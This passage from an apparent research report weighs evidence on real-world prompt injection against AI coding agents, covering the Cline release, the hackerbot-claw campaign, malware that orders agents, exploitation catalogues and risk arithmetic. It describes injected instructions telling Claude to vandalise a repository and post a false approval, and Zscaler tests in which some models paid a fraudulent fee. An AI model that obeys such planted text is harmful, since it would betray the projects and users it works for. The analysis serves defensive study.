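| Claude obeyed it | Inferred | Khan's tests on a copy; no published log |
| Someone tampered with the release workflow's cache | Inferred | Unusual failures that match a known tool |
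| The attacker got the npm token this way | Inferred | The tampered workflow had access to the token; no rival explanation |
| Someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Documented | Cline's statements and npm's records |
| The person who opened the issue also published the release | Disputed | See below |
| The release installed OpenClaw on users' machines | Documented, without a count | Package contents and Microsoft's observation |
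| The installation endangered those users | Disputed | StepSecurity against Endor Labs and Cline |

Bargury claims "high confidence" that the person who opened the issue also published the release three weeks later. But his working notes, published as mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list the same link as low confidence, with no direct evidence for it. The published post gives no new evidence to justify the higher rating. A second person could have obtained the token from the first, a possibility also raised in the notes. Bargury used an AI tool in his investigation, and an earlier draft listed it as moderately likely that Khan himself ran the attacker's account, until Khan denied it.

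Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter. A day earlier, the same account had targeted a test repository that New Relic, a software monitoring company, had set up to invite such attempts. The harmless payload also fits this theory. A commenter on LWN pointed out that someone able to run an installation script could have installed anything, including a program for controlling the machine remotely.

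Even if the theory is right, the Cline incident should still count as field exploitation, because Cline had not authorised anyone to attack its live repository or publish software to its users. Khan counts as a researcher here because he confined his tests to a copy, unlike someone who changes strangers' computers without permission, whatever they hoped to prove. A stricter definition that required intent to steal or destroy would exclude the case and leave no confirmed example among the incidents covered here.

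Prompt injection was only one cause of the release. Cline also left a report unanswered for 39 days, shared a cache between a public-facing job and a release job, and failed to revoke a token it knew was at risk. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the release. Injection mattered because it let anyone with a GitHub account start the attack. Rizwan now compares the triage workflow to giving every GitHub user access to a command line.

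The package advisory lists no CVE number, so anyone who measures real attacks by searching CVE records would miss the most complete case available.

### hackerbot-claw and the two refusals

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the automated workflows of well-known projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The campaign lasted until 2 March 2026. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, another StepSecurity report, counts at least seven target repositories. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarizes a report by the monitoring company Datadog, gives nine.

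The break-ins that succeeded did not involve prompt injection, although press coverage concentrated on an AI attacking other AIs. They exploited ordinary programming mistakes in workflows that ran code from outsiders' pull requests or treated a file name or branch name as a command. Sharma says in one place that the attacker ran code in at least four projects, and in another that it was at least six.

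The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. The attacker stole an access token and used it to change the repository directly 19 minutes after the compromised workflow ran. The attacker then made the repository private and deleted years of releases. At awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours, and the last two worked.

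Attacks on two other targets also involved prompt injection. At ambient-code/platform, the attacker opened a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts work on a project. The project's automated reviewer loaded the attacker's version, which contained instructions for Claude to alter the README, publish the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. The attacker then tried a subtler version, written to look like ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused again.

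The evidence is unusually good because GitHub preserved a summary of the second session that includes the model's reasoning, whereas the AIShellJack tests left no such record. The summary shows that Claude had recognised that the instructions came from the pull request it was reviewing.

Sharma points out that the workflow also limited Claude's tools, so it could not have changed any files even if it had obeyed. But Claude could post comments, and one of the attacker's requests was for a comment falsely approving the change. Claude's refusal seems to have been the only barrier to that request.

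Datadog was the other target. According to sysdesign-wiki, after a conventional attack on one Datadog repository, the attacker wrote issues containing injected text aimed at a Claude workflow in another. The attempt failed, which sysdesign-wiki attributes to the defences of Anthropic's GitHub tool. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* also describes the attempt. The main account, *When an AI agent came knocking*, is by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who all work for Datadog, so the evidence that the attack failed comes largely from the target itself.

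The campaign allows a rare comparison because one attacker tried both ordinary attacks and prompt injection in the same few days. The ordinary attacks worked on most of their targets, while the injections failed on both of theirs. Two targets are too few to calculate a success rate, and the targets differed in more than the type of attack. Still, this attacker had a list of known workflow weaknesses and would have had little reason to prefer injection afterwards.

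The refusals also don't show that Cline's workflow would have been safe with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was reviewing changes when it found instructions that would have vandalised the project. The text in Khan's tests was closer to a request for routine job preparation, and it appeared within the workflow's own instructions. Researchers would have to test both models on both texts to separate the effect of the model from that of the wording.

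It is also unclear whether a criminal was behind hackerbot-claw. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* says the bot posted a log of its successful attacks on its public profile, which a thief would have good reason to avoid. But nobody has reported that the targets gave permission, and security researchers don't normally delete another company's releases.

### Malware that gives the agent its orders

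In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the packages searched the machines that ran them for AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini, then used these tools to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency.

The malware was already running with the developer's permissions when it sent the attacker's malicious prompt to a coding agent. The agent received the prompt as if it came from the user, rather than encountering it while working on a task for the developer.

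As in NVIDIA's test with a malicious library, the question is how much risk the agent adds. Code that can start a coding agent can usually search the developer's files without one. Using an agent may help the attacker somewhat, because a model can adapt its search to each machine, and security software that looks for known malicious code won't find it in an ordinary request. But evidence from other malware suggests these gains may be small. In mid-2025, the Russian group that CrowdStrike calls FANCY BEAR used LAMEHUG, a program that used a language model to write its commands. CrowdStrike found no meaningful improvement over traditional malware.

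Nx's users could have protected themselves by delaying the installation of new package versions, as StepSecurity generally recommends, or by keeping valuable credentials off their machines. The usual advice about prompt injection would not have helped them much. Filtering HTML comments or refusing to read strangers' issues does not stop a program that gives the agent instructions directly, and an approval prompt may not help if the program can choose the agent's startup settings.

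In July 2025, an outsider added code to an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The code was supposed to start the agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon reported that a mistake in the code kept it from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The main flaw was in how Amazon controlled changes to its own code. People often cite the attack as prompt injection because the outsider's instructions were text for a model, but those instructions arrived as part of the product.

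hackerbot-claw's campaign included an attack of this type as well. Someone used the access stolen from Trivy to publish a tampered version of its editor extension on Open VSX. According to Pillar Security, the extension told developers' own AI assistants to look for credentials, in ordinary language. Aqua Security removed the extension and revoked the token that had published it.

The hackerbot-claw campaign therefore includes ordinary break-ins, failed prompt injections and malware that called an agent. Recording it in a database as a single AI attack would hide these differences.

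### CrowdStrike's count of more than 90 organisations

The most frequently repeated figure about real attacks comes from the security company CrowdStrike. On 24 February 2026, it stated that attackers were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency (CrowdStrike, 2026).

On its own, this sounds like 90 successful prompt injections, and the trade press understood it that way. MeriTalk reported that attackers had exploited more than 90 organisations by manipulating AI tools, and eSecurity Planet's *Crowdstrike 2026 Global Threat Report* used the term "prompt injection" to explain the findings about attacks on AI systems.

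In the full report's account of the Nx attack, CrowdStrike writes that its teams responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. That number matches the headline, as do the references to the victims' own AI tools, generated commands, and the theft of credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike doesn't explicitly connect the two passages, so the headline may combine several incidents, but the match is close enough that the count almost certainly refers to Nx.

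If so, CrowdStrike's figure describes one campaign in which malware called the agent, and it includes no known case of prompt injection as defined here. CrowdStrike uses "injecting" more loosely, for any malicious prompt that reaches a model. The term has no single agreed meaning, so this isn't an error, but it means the figure can't be used to count agents hijacked by strangers' text.

The announcement also makes a stronger claim than the report supports. "More than 90" counts CrowdStrike customers where the malicious Nx code ran. The number where an AI tool helped to steal something could be lower, because some customers may not have had Claude or Gemini installed, and where they did, the model may have refused or produced commands that found nothing. The report gives no number for any of these outcomes.

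The figure is probably too low as a measure of the Nx attack's reach, because it covers only organisations that CrowdStrike assisted. It excludes organisations that used another security company or never noticed the malware.

CrowdStrike's analysts discuss prompt injection separately, a few pages later in the same report, and are much more cautious than the headline suggests. They say attackers have "begun experimenting" with it and cite one reported case, in which a phishing email contained hidden text to confuse an AI system that sorts mail. They judge that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

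Two other findings from the report are easy to misread in the same way. The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" concerns attackers who use AI for their own work, such as writing phishing emails, and doesn't measure attacks on coding agents. The report also describes criminals exploiting a "code injection" flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, to install ransomware. Unlike prompt injection, code injection is a conventional software flaw that doesn't require a model to follow instructions.

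### Ordinary malware under an agent's name

Some attackers exploit only the popularity of coding agents. Pluto Security (2026) describes a campaign on Open VSX in which unrelated accounts republished legitimate editor extensions with a small malicious addition. Some copies had names related to Claude, Cline, Cursor or Gemini. Others were document viewers, colour themes and database tools, which suggests the attackers chose whatever developers were likely to install.

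CrowdStrike reports a related case from the third quarter of 2025, a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp. It imitated a genuine server that lets agents send email through the company Postmark, and it forwarded users' messages to the attacker. An agent had to use the server for this to work, but nobody had to deceive the agent, because the server's own code copied every email.

These incidents belong in a list of risks to people who use coding agents, but they are poor evidence about prompt injection, as are the ClawHub skills that install password-stealing malware. Counting them as injection attacks would make injection look far more common than the known cases justify.

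### The incidents compared

| Case | Date | Role of injection | Confirmed harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | January to February 2026 | Probably the way in | Stolen token; unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads; OpenClaw on an unknown number of machines | Strong for the attempt and the release, indirect for the link between them |
| hackerbot-claw at ambient-code | 28 February 2026 | Tried twice; Claude refused | None | Strong: workflow logs and the model's recorded reasoning |
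| hackerbot-claw at Datadog | February to March 2026 | Tried through issues; failed | None reported from the injection | Moderate: mainly the target's own account |
| hackerbot-claw at Trivy and awesome-go | February to March 2026 | None | Stolen tokens; Trivy's releases deleted | Strong: workflow logs and, for Trivy, Aqua Security's disclosure |
| Tampered Trivy extension | February to March 2026 | None as defined here; malware gave agents orders | No victim count found | Moderate: Aqua Security confirmed a suspicious extension, and Pillar Security described its purpose |
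| Nx packages | August 2025 | None as defined here; malware gave agents orders | Malicious code ran at more than 90 CrowdStrike customers | Strong for the malware, weak for what the agents did |
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | None as defined here; the instructions were in the product | None, according to Amazon | Moderate: the vendor's own statement |
| postmark-mcp | Third quarter of 2025 | None | Users' emails forwarded to an attacker | Moderate: CrowdStrike's summary, without a count |
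| Copied extensions on Open VSX | 2026 | None | No victim count found | Moderate: one security company's analysis |

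## Exploitation catalogues, base rates and explanations for the gap

Of the incidents above, only the Cline compromise probably began with a model following instructions in a stranger's text. Few security teams have time to reconstruct a case like that, so they check whether attackers use a flaw by looking up its CVE number in public sources that track exploitation. These sources record no attacks using the coding-agent flaws checked below, but that would be likely even if attackers exploited coding agents as often as other software.

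### How a flaw enters the KEV catalogue

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have used, had 1,371 entries in mid-2025. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update to be listed. The evidence must show that someone ran or tried to run malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, even if the target was a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count.

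Each of these conditions can keep prompt injection out of the catalogue. The advisory for the Cline release lists no CVE number, and CISA can't add an entry without one. If injected text gets an agent to post a secret using its own tools, the attacker has supplied no code, and CISA's rule about malicious code doesn't make clear whether that would qualify. A flaw can also be left out for lack of a remedy. runZero's *KEVology* describes a Windows flaw that was still missing from the catalogue because agencies had no straightforward way to deal with it. Vendors can fix a faulty approval check, but they have no update that makes a model reliably separate instructions from data.

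CISA sometimes knows about attacks that have not been publicly reported. SecurityWeek noticed KEV entries for which no public report of an attack seemed to exist, and CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited every flaw on the list. Absence from KEV is therefore slightly stronger evidence that a flaw has not been exploited than absence from the news is.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue does include AI software. In March 2026 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, and a CVE number for a malicious release of the Trivy scanner, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). It added another Langflow flaw on 5 August, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). Attackers can reach a Langflow server over the internet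 without an account, and they don't have to wait for anyone to give an agent a task. The Trivy case is closer to Cline's, since in both someone published an unauthorised release of a developer tool. The Cline release has neither a CVE number nor a KEV entry, although the Trivy release also did more harm, because it stole credentials.

A KEV entry does not prove that criminals were involved. For example, SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* covers a Linux flaw that AI agents had reportedly exploited inside an OpenAI environment. US federal agencies must act on KEV entries either way. Since June 2026, under a directive that replaced CISA's older rules (CISA, 2026), their deadlines also depend on whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them.

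### A forecast and a dated snapshot

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, uses a machine learning model trained on past exploitation to estimate the probability of exploitation activity against a CVE in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that more than 170 experts helped design the third version, which distinguished exploited flaws 82% better than earlier models.

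Because the model learns from recorded attacks, it can't learn much about kinds of attack missing from the records. It will score a flaw in a coding agent largely by its resemblance to flaws in other software. A high score is also not evidence of an attack. If the forecasts are accurate, about five in every hundred flaws with a score of 5% will be exploited in the next month.

CISA attaches an "exploitation" field to CVE records. The field comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that helps organisations decide how urgently to fix a flaw. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* defines the field's three values. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means that typical attack code is available or that the way to exploit the flaw is well known. "Active" requires reliable evidence, with credible public reporting,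 that real attackers are using the exploit.

According to CISA's guide, the field records what was known at the time and does not predict anything, so each answer should carry a date. In practice, the field isn't entirely separate from KEV. The example in CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* is a KEV entry marked "active".

### The readings for coding agents

These are the readings for seven flaws in Cursor. The exploitation values come from CISA and appear in official records such as MITRE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025). The KEV and EPSS readings come from sites that republish official data, including OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50548* and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). A dash means no dated reading was found.

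| CVE | In KEV | EPSS | CISA's exploitation field | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54130 | – | – | None, 5 August 2025 | MITRE |
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute) | No, 29 March 2026 | 1.72%, 18 June 2026 | None, 5 August 2025; unchanged on 19 April 2026 | OpenCVE, CVELogic, CVE Program |
| CVE-2025-54136 | – | 7.53%, 17 June 2026 | None, 17 June 2026 | Exploit Intel |
| CVE-2025-62354 | – | 1.23%, 20 June 2026 | None, 20 June 2026 | Exploit Intel |
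| CVE-2026-26268 | – | 0.48%, 16 June 2026 | None, 16 June 2026 | Exploit Intel |
| CVE-2026-50548 | No, 6 August 2026 | No score, 6 August 2026 | None, 25 June 2026; unchanged on 23 August 2026 | OpenCVE, CVE Program |
| CVE-2026-50549 | – | – | None, 25 June 2026 | CVE Program |

The only exploitation status available for the June 2026 Claude Code and Gemini CLI records is the "none" that CISA entered on the day they were published. Status in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is available for only two of the flaws, and the more recent check dates from early August. CISA could have added any of the flaws to the catalogue since then.

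The EPSS scores are low but unstable. CVE-2025-54136 had a score of 0.77% on 7 June and 7.53% ten days later. CurXecute's score also jumped in June, by 1.35 percentage points in a day, which CVELogic interpreted as "growing attacker interest". The jump doesn't show that, because a score can change when the model or its inputs change, even if nobody is attacking. Such a change could explain why the scores of two Cursor flaws rose within the same fortnight. Even at 7.53%, the estimated odds were about twelve to one against any exploitation in the following month.

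CISA's field may also be out of date for CurXecute. By 24 February 2026, the vulnerability site CVEFeed listed three public exploits on GitHub for the vulnerability, but the field was still "none" in April. If any of the three works, "none" was no longer correct by CERT/CC's definition.

Publicly listed exploits may not work. An automated analysis on Exploit Intel's page for CurXecute rates one piece of public code as "suspicious" and its reliability as "theoretical". For two other Cursor flaws, the site lists a repository whose described targets are network routers and remote-access software (CVE-2025-54136) and a scanner that looks for signs of compromise but contains no exploit (CVE-2026-26268). Counting public exploits from such sites therefore requires opening each one first.

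### How many CVEs anyone exploits

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known vulnerabilities. The best recent figure comes from EPSS's own data. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities being exploited every month. There were somewhat fewer than 300,000 CVE records at the time, so the monthly share was a little over 4%. The share ever exploited must be at least that high. SecPod, a security vendor, puts it at 2% to 7% but cites no data. About 5% is a reasonable working figure for detected exploitation.

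KEV is far more selective. Its 1,371 entries amount to less than half a percent of all CVEs.

At these rates, the absence of recorded exploitation proves little. Provimedia counted 25 CVE entries with 2026 numbers for Claude Code and Cursor. If each had the usual 5% chance of detected exploitation, independently of the others, the expected number of exploited flaws would be 1.25, and the chance of finding none would be 28% (0.95^25). At KEV's rate, the chance that none of the 25 would appear in the catalogue is about 89%. New flaws have also had less time to attract attackers, which makes finding none even more likely.

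The general rate may be too high for coding agents, because many of them update themselves, which may give attackers weeks to use a flaw rather than years. Some flaws in KEV were more than a decade old when CISA added them, presumably because many organisations had never installed the fix. The rate could instead be too low, because the CVE list includes many obscure products that nobody bothers to attack, whereas coding agents are popular and often have access to valuable credentials.

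Prompt injection is also harder for network defences to detect. They recognise many attacks by matching traffic to known patterns, but injected text reaches the agent inside an ordinary encrypted page from a site like GitHub, and the attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways. To the extent that EPSS relies on records from these defences, it will miss such attacks. It will also miss attacks that have no CVE number to link records to, such as "Comment and Control", to which none of the three vendors assigned one.

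### Perhaps few attackers bother

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley examined a similar puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Internet users had weak passwords and careless habits that attackers could exploit, yet most users came to no harm in any given year. Florêncio and Herley argue that an attacker who targets many people must profit on average, counting failed attacks. An attacker may be able to guess one person's password from their dog's name, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the accounts would yield.

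If each attempt costs c and has probability p of earning g, a mass attack is profitable only when p × g is greater than c. Suppose an attacker spends $50 worth of time studying a project and writing text for its agent, and the text works 1% of the time. Each success would have to earn more than $5,000. If the attacker could reuse the same text everywhere for five cents per attempt, with the same success rate, the break-even point would fall to $5.

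Attacks on coding agents seem closer to the kind that takes work for each target. More than half of those in the GitHub study addressed a particular agent that the target project ran. The attacker often can't see which model or approval settings the target uses, and a text that works today may fail after the next model update. An attacker who steals a token still has to find a use or a buyer for it to gain anything.

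Attackers can steal the same credentials more easily by other means. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread ordinary malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Copying a repository takes little effort, and the malware doesn't depend on how a model reacts.

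The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the March Langflow flaw within 20 hours of the advisory, before any attack code was public, according to Help Net Security. The attackers took keys and credentials. CurXecute became public in August 2025, but none of the sources checked here records an attack through it. Attackers can send requests directly to a Langflow server on the internet, whereas CurXecute works only if a developer has connected the assistant to a suitable service and asks it a question that triggers the attack.

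One live attack on developers' agents left unusually good evidence of its earnings, because payments to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet are public. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a site posing as the home of a Python library, with hidden text telling agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Four of 26 models paid in Zscaler's tests, but Zscaler found no payments in the attacker's wallet for the amount the site requested.

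The attacker could have used other wallets, and few coding agents can spend money. Still, a payment would show up in this wallet even if nobody noticed or reported the attack. Zscaler suggests that the attacker chose fees of $1 to $5 to avoid suspicion. With fees that low, many visitors would have to pay for the site to earn much.

Florêncio and Herley's economic argument explains why criminals might not bother with thousands of small projects like Ana's, but it is much weaker for a single valuable target such as a popular package. Whoever planted the text in Cline's issue tracker needed only one success, because anyone with the project's publishing token could reach a large number of developers.

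### Perhaps nobody recognises the attacks

Suppose instead that the tea seller had asked Ana's agent for her GitHub token, and that a stranger logged in with it a month later. GitHub would see a valid token. Ana's computer might have a log of the commands her agent ran, but such logs rarely record which text in the model's context led to a particular command. If she noticed anything, she would probably suspect a phishing email or a malicious package.

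Security companies have the same difficulty with other stolen credentials. According to @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える*, the security company Trellix found criminals selling stolen login sessions for Claude. An attacker who uses a stolen session looks like the legitimate user, so the login details alone may not reveal the theft, let alone how it happened.

The people who investigated the Cline compromise had more help than most investigators. Khan had already tested an attack on the same workflow, and Bargury could recover the deleted issue from a public archive. Without this help, Cline would have known that someone had used its token but might never have suspected that an issue title was involved.

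The companies that run the models could count how often their agents encounter injected text in real sessions and how often the agents follow it. Anthropic's system cards report success rates from tests rather than from real sessions. Privacy limits what these companies can inspect and publish, and they gain little from announcing that attackers have hijacked their products.

### What would tell the explanations apart

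Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Observation | If few attacks occur | If attacks go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy projects whose agents read strangers' text | Hostile text seldom arrives | Hostile text arrives regularly |
| Decoy credentials that only an agent could leak | Almost nobody tries to use them | Strangers keep trying to use them |
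| Investigations of stolen developer credentials, with complete agent logs | Phishing, malware and carelessly published keys account for nearly all | Injection accounts for a noticeable share |
| Vendors' counts of injected text in real sessions | About as rare as public searches suggest | Much more common than public searches suggest |
| Tools recovered from criminals | Little or nothing written for coding agents | Working injections for coding agents |

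Decoy credentials would be particularly informative because investigators would not have to reconstruct the model's reasoning. If a fake token exists only in the environment of one agent that reads text from strangers, an attempt to use the token suggests that it leaked through the agent or the machine it runs on. Researchers could run an identical decoy without an agent to estimate how many thefts have another cause.

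The GitHub search is the best existing evidence that few attacks occur. It didn't depend on victims noticing anything, and its total would probably be higher than 43 if many attacks through hidden text in public issues were going unrecognised. Many attacks could still have gone undetected in the material the search missed.

The crude texts that Google found on the web also support the economic explanation. Attackers could have copied researchers' published methods for free, but SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". Some attackers may be taking a more serious interest. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint found the same text in many places, and that it appeared to be a test, possibly to learn which AI systems would respond.

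### Criminal injection tools: offers and use

If prompt injection paid well, we would expect criminals to sell tools for it, and in August 2026 the trade press reported that they do. The later version of eSecurity Planet's article, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), credits research that the email security company Proofpoint published in July.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint obtained examples of the output, so the tools do exist, but its analysts found it "debatable" whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as the attacker intended.

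Proofpoint's examples mostly target assistants that read a person's mail or summarise meetings, and none targets a coding agent. Of the four formats, a coding agent would most often read web pages. In Proofpoint's web page example, the criminals planned to put the instructions in an advertisement.

Proofpoint also says it has seen little use of prompt injection, and that most reporting on it comes from research and speculation rather than attacks in the wild. Its explanation, which is close to Florêncio and Herley's, is that criminals are "not sufficiently incentivized" to change their methods on a large scale while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint labels this explanation as speculation, and expects more attacks as companies deploy more agents. Underhill likewise notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

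The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security. The figure combines all three topics, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from prompt injection. Overall discussion of AI grew by 45% over the same period, which accounts for much of the rise. Forum members also discuss attacks they have read about in the news.

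Advertisements are poor evidence that a product works. @IT reports that Bitsight could not verify the results one seller claimed for an AI hacking tool, and that Trellix could not confirm the performance of another. Sophos has seen more criminals trying to hire AI specialists, including "prompt engineers", but that job title covers many tasks besides injection. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages.

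A seller who charges monthly earns money whether or not the buyer's attacks succeed, so the advertisements show that someone expects demand for injection tools, but not that any buyer has profited. Proofpoint names only one case from the wild, the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found.

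## How to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk

Nobody has measured how often injected text leads to a successful attack on a coding agent. The available evidence is indirect, and some kinds count for much more than others. A project team can use simple arithmetic to work out how much weight to give each kind and estimate a rough range for its own risk.

### How far each kind of evidence should move an estimate

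Evidence helps to settle whether prompt injection attacks are common or rare only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if attacks are common, divided by its probability if they are rare. Multiplying the old odds that attacks are common by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

For illustration, "common" means an average of five compromises a year as serious as Cline's, and "rare" means an average of one every two years. The table starts from even odds. Its probabilities are either assumed or calculated from assumed averages with the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently.

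| Evidence after one year | Probability if common | Probability if rare | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in "common" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has published a working demonstration | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Exactly one confirmed compromise, if investigators trace every case | 3.4% | 30% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Exactly one confirmed compromise, if they trace one case in ten | 30% | 4.8% | About 6 | 86% |
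| No entry in KEV, if each compromise has a 5% chance of leading to one | 78% | 98% | 0.80 | 44% |

Vendors pay bounties for demonstrations and security companies use them to attract customers, so researchers publish them whether or not criminals are carrying out attacks. A demonstration therefore shows that an attack is possible but hardly changes an estimate of how often it happens.

A confirmed incident is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how many cases investigators trace. If they trace every case, one confirmed incident in a year means there was only one, which favours "rare" by nine to one. If they trace one case in ten, a single confirmed incident suggests that others went unnoticed, which favours "common". People who draw opposite conclusions from the Cline compromise may disagree only about how often anyone recognises such an attack. If Cline's token turned out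 to have leaked some other way, the count would be zero, which favours "rare" at both tracing rates.

Absence from KEV is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few compromises of this kind would lead to an entry. If half of them did, the ratio would be about 0.11 instead of 0.80, and absence would be strong evidence.

Multiplying the ratios together works only if the pieces of evidence are independent for a given frequency. Incident reports and KEV entries are not independent, because both depend on somebody recognising the attack.

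### Why published attack code can still matter for a single flaw

Data on ordinary software seem to contradict the first row of the table. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Records from four security companies showed that attackers exploited 3.7% of them within a year. For flaws with published exploit code, the share was 16.5%.

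Figures like these yield likelihood ratios for a different question, whether attackers will use one particular flaw:

| What is known about the flaw | Share of exploited flaws | Share of other flaws | Likelihood ratio | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 6 or more | 78.7% | 55.6% | 1.4 | Allodi and Massacci |
| Published exploit code | 39.6% | 7.6% | 5.2 | Jacobs and colleagues |
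| Exploit code built into an attack toolkit | 11.4% | 0.7% | About 16 | Jacobs and colleagues |

Published exploit code can help attackers choose which flaws to exploit, but its existence doesn't show how many attacks occur in total. Some of the link between published code and exploitation also arises because researchers and attackers both prefer popular products. But when Jacobs and colleagues held the vendor and several other features constant, the odds of exploitation were still about 4.5 times as high for flaws with published code.

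An older study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), found a weaker link between public exploit code and real attacks. Among flaws not used in criminals' exploit kits, Symantec's records showed attacks on 4.1% of those with public exploit code and 2.1% of those without. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites another study by Allodi and Massacci, which concluded that public code was not a good indicator of real attacks.

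Either ratio would be hard to apply to coding agents. Most of the known injection flaws became known through a demonstration, so the existence of a demonstration barely distinguishes one flaw from another. Jacobs and colleagues also took their published exploit code from Exploit-DB, an established archive. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, GitHub gained 1,591 exploits in 2022 and Exploit-DB only 196. Some of the GitHub code listed as exploits for Cursor's flaws doesn't attack Cursor.

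Criminals' own tools would be far better evidence. In the 2013 data, Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the flaws in exploit kits sold on the black market, compared with under 3% of flaws overall. A flaw's inclusion in a kit therefore raises the odds of a recorded attack more than a hundredfold, although Symantec may have watched more closely for attacks that came in popular kits. The injection tools that Proofpoint found on criminal forums don't justify a similar increase for coding agents, because none of the examples targeted one.

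### Multiplying the six steps

To estimate frequency directly, one can follow the steps of an attack and multiply:

expected compromises = items read × share carrying hostile instructions × chance the agent follows × chance safeguards fail × chance the attacker gains

The first two factors cover whether an attacker plants the text and whether the assistant reads it. The third covers whether the model follows the text and takes the resulting action, and the last two cover the remaining steps. Each factor is a probability that applies only to the cases that got through the previous step.

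Here is a worked example for all the agents that read public issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub:

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Items agents read in a year | 100 million | Assumed |
| Share carrying hostile instructions | 43 in 142.7 million | Measured on GitHub, hidden text only |
| Chance the agent follows | 0.3% or 84.1% | Measured in two very different tests |
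| Chance safeguards fail | 50% | Assumed |
| Chance the attacker gains | 50% | Assumed |

The agents would read about 30 hostile items. The low success rate, which Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding with extended thinking, gives 0.02 compromises a year, or one every 44 years. The high rate, which Liu and colleagues measured for Cursor with every command approved in advance, gives about six a year.

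Neither test used issues filed by strangers. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found, only one model obeyed any of them, and it did so in 19% of cases. That rate gives about 1.4 compromises a year. It is the most relevant of the three rates, though it comes from a single small model with imitation tools.

The chance that the agent follows the injected text accounts for most of the range in the estimate, because the high rate is 280 times the low one. The assumed factors matter less. For example, varying the chance that safeguards fail from 5% to 100% would change the result by a factor of 20. The GitHub search certainly missed some attacks, but this would matter as much only if the true number of hostile items were also 280 times higher, about 12,000 instead of 43.

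A company that has tested its own agent may know to within a factor of two or three how often the agent follows injected instructions. Its largest uncertainty is then how much hostile text will reach the agent.

Multiplying averages also gives a wrong estimate when the factors are correlated. Suppose one agent in ten obeys half of all hostile texts and the others obey none, so the average success rate is 5%. For 30 hostile texts, multiplying gives an estimate of 1.5 successes. That is the correct average if the texts reach agents at random, but if attackers send all 30 to the weak agents, about 15 succeed, which is ten times the estimate.

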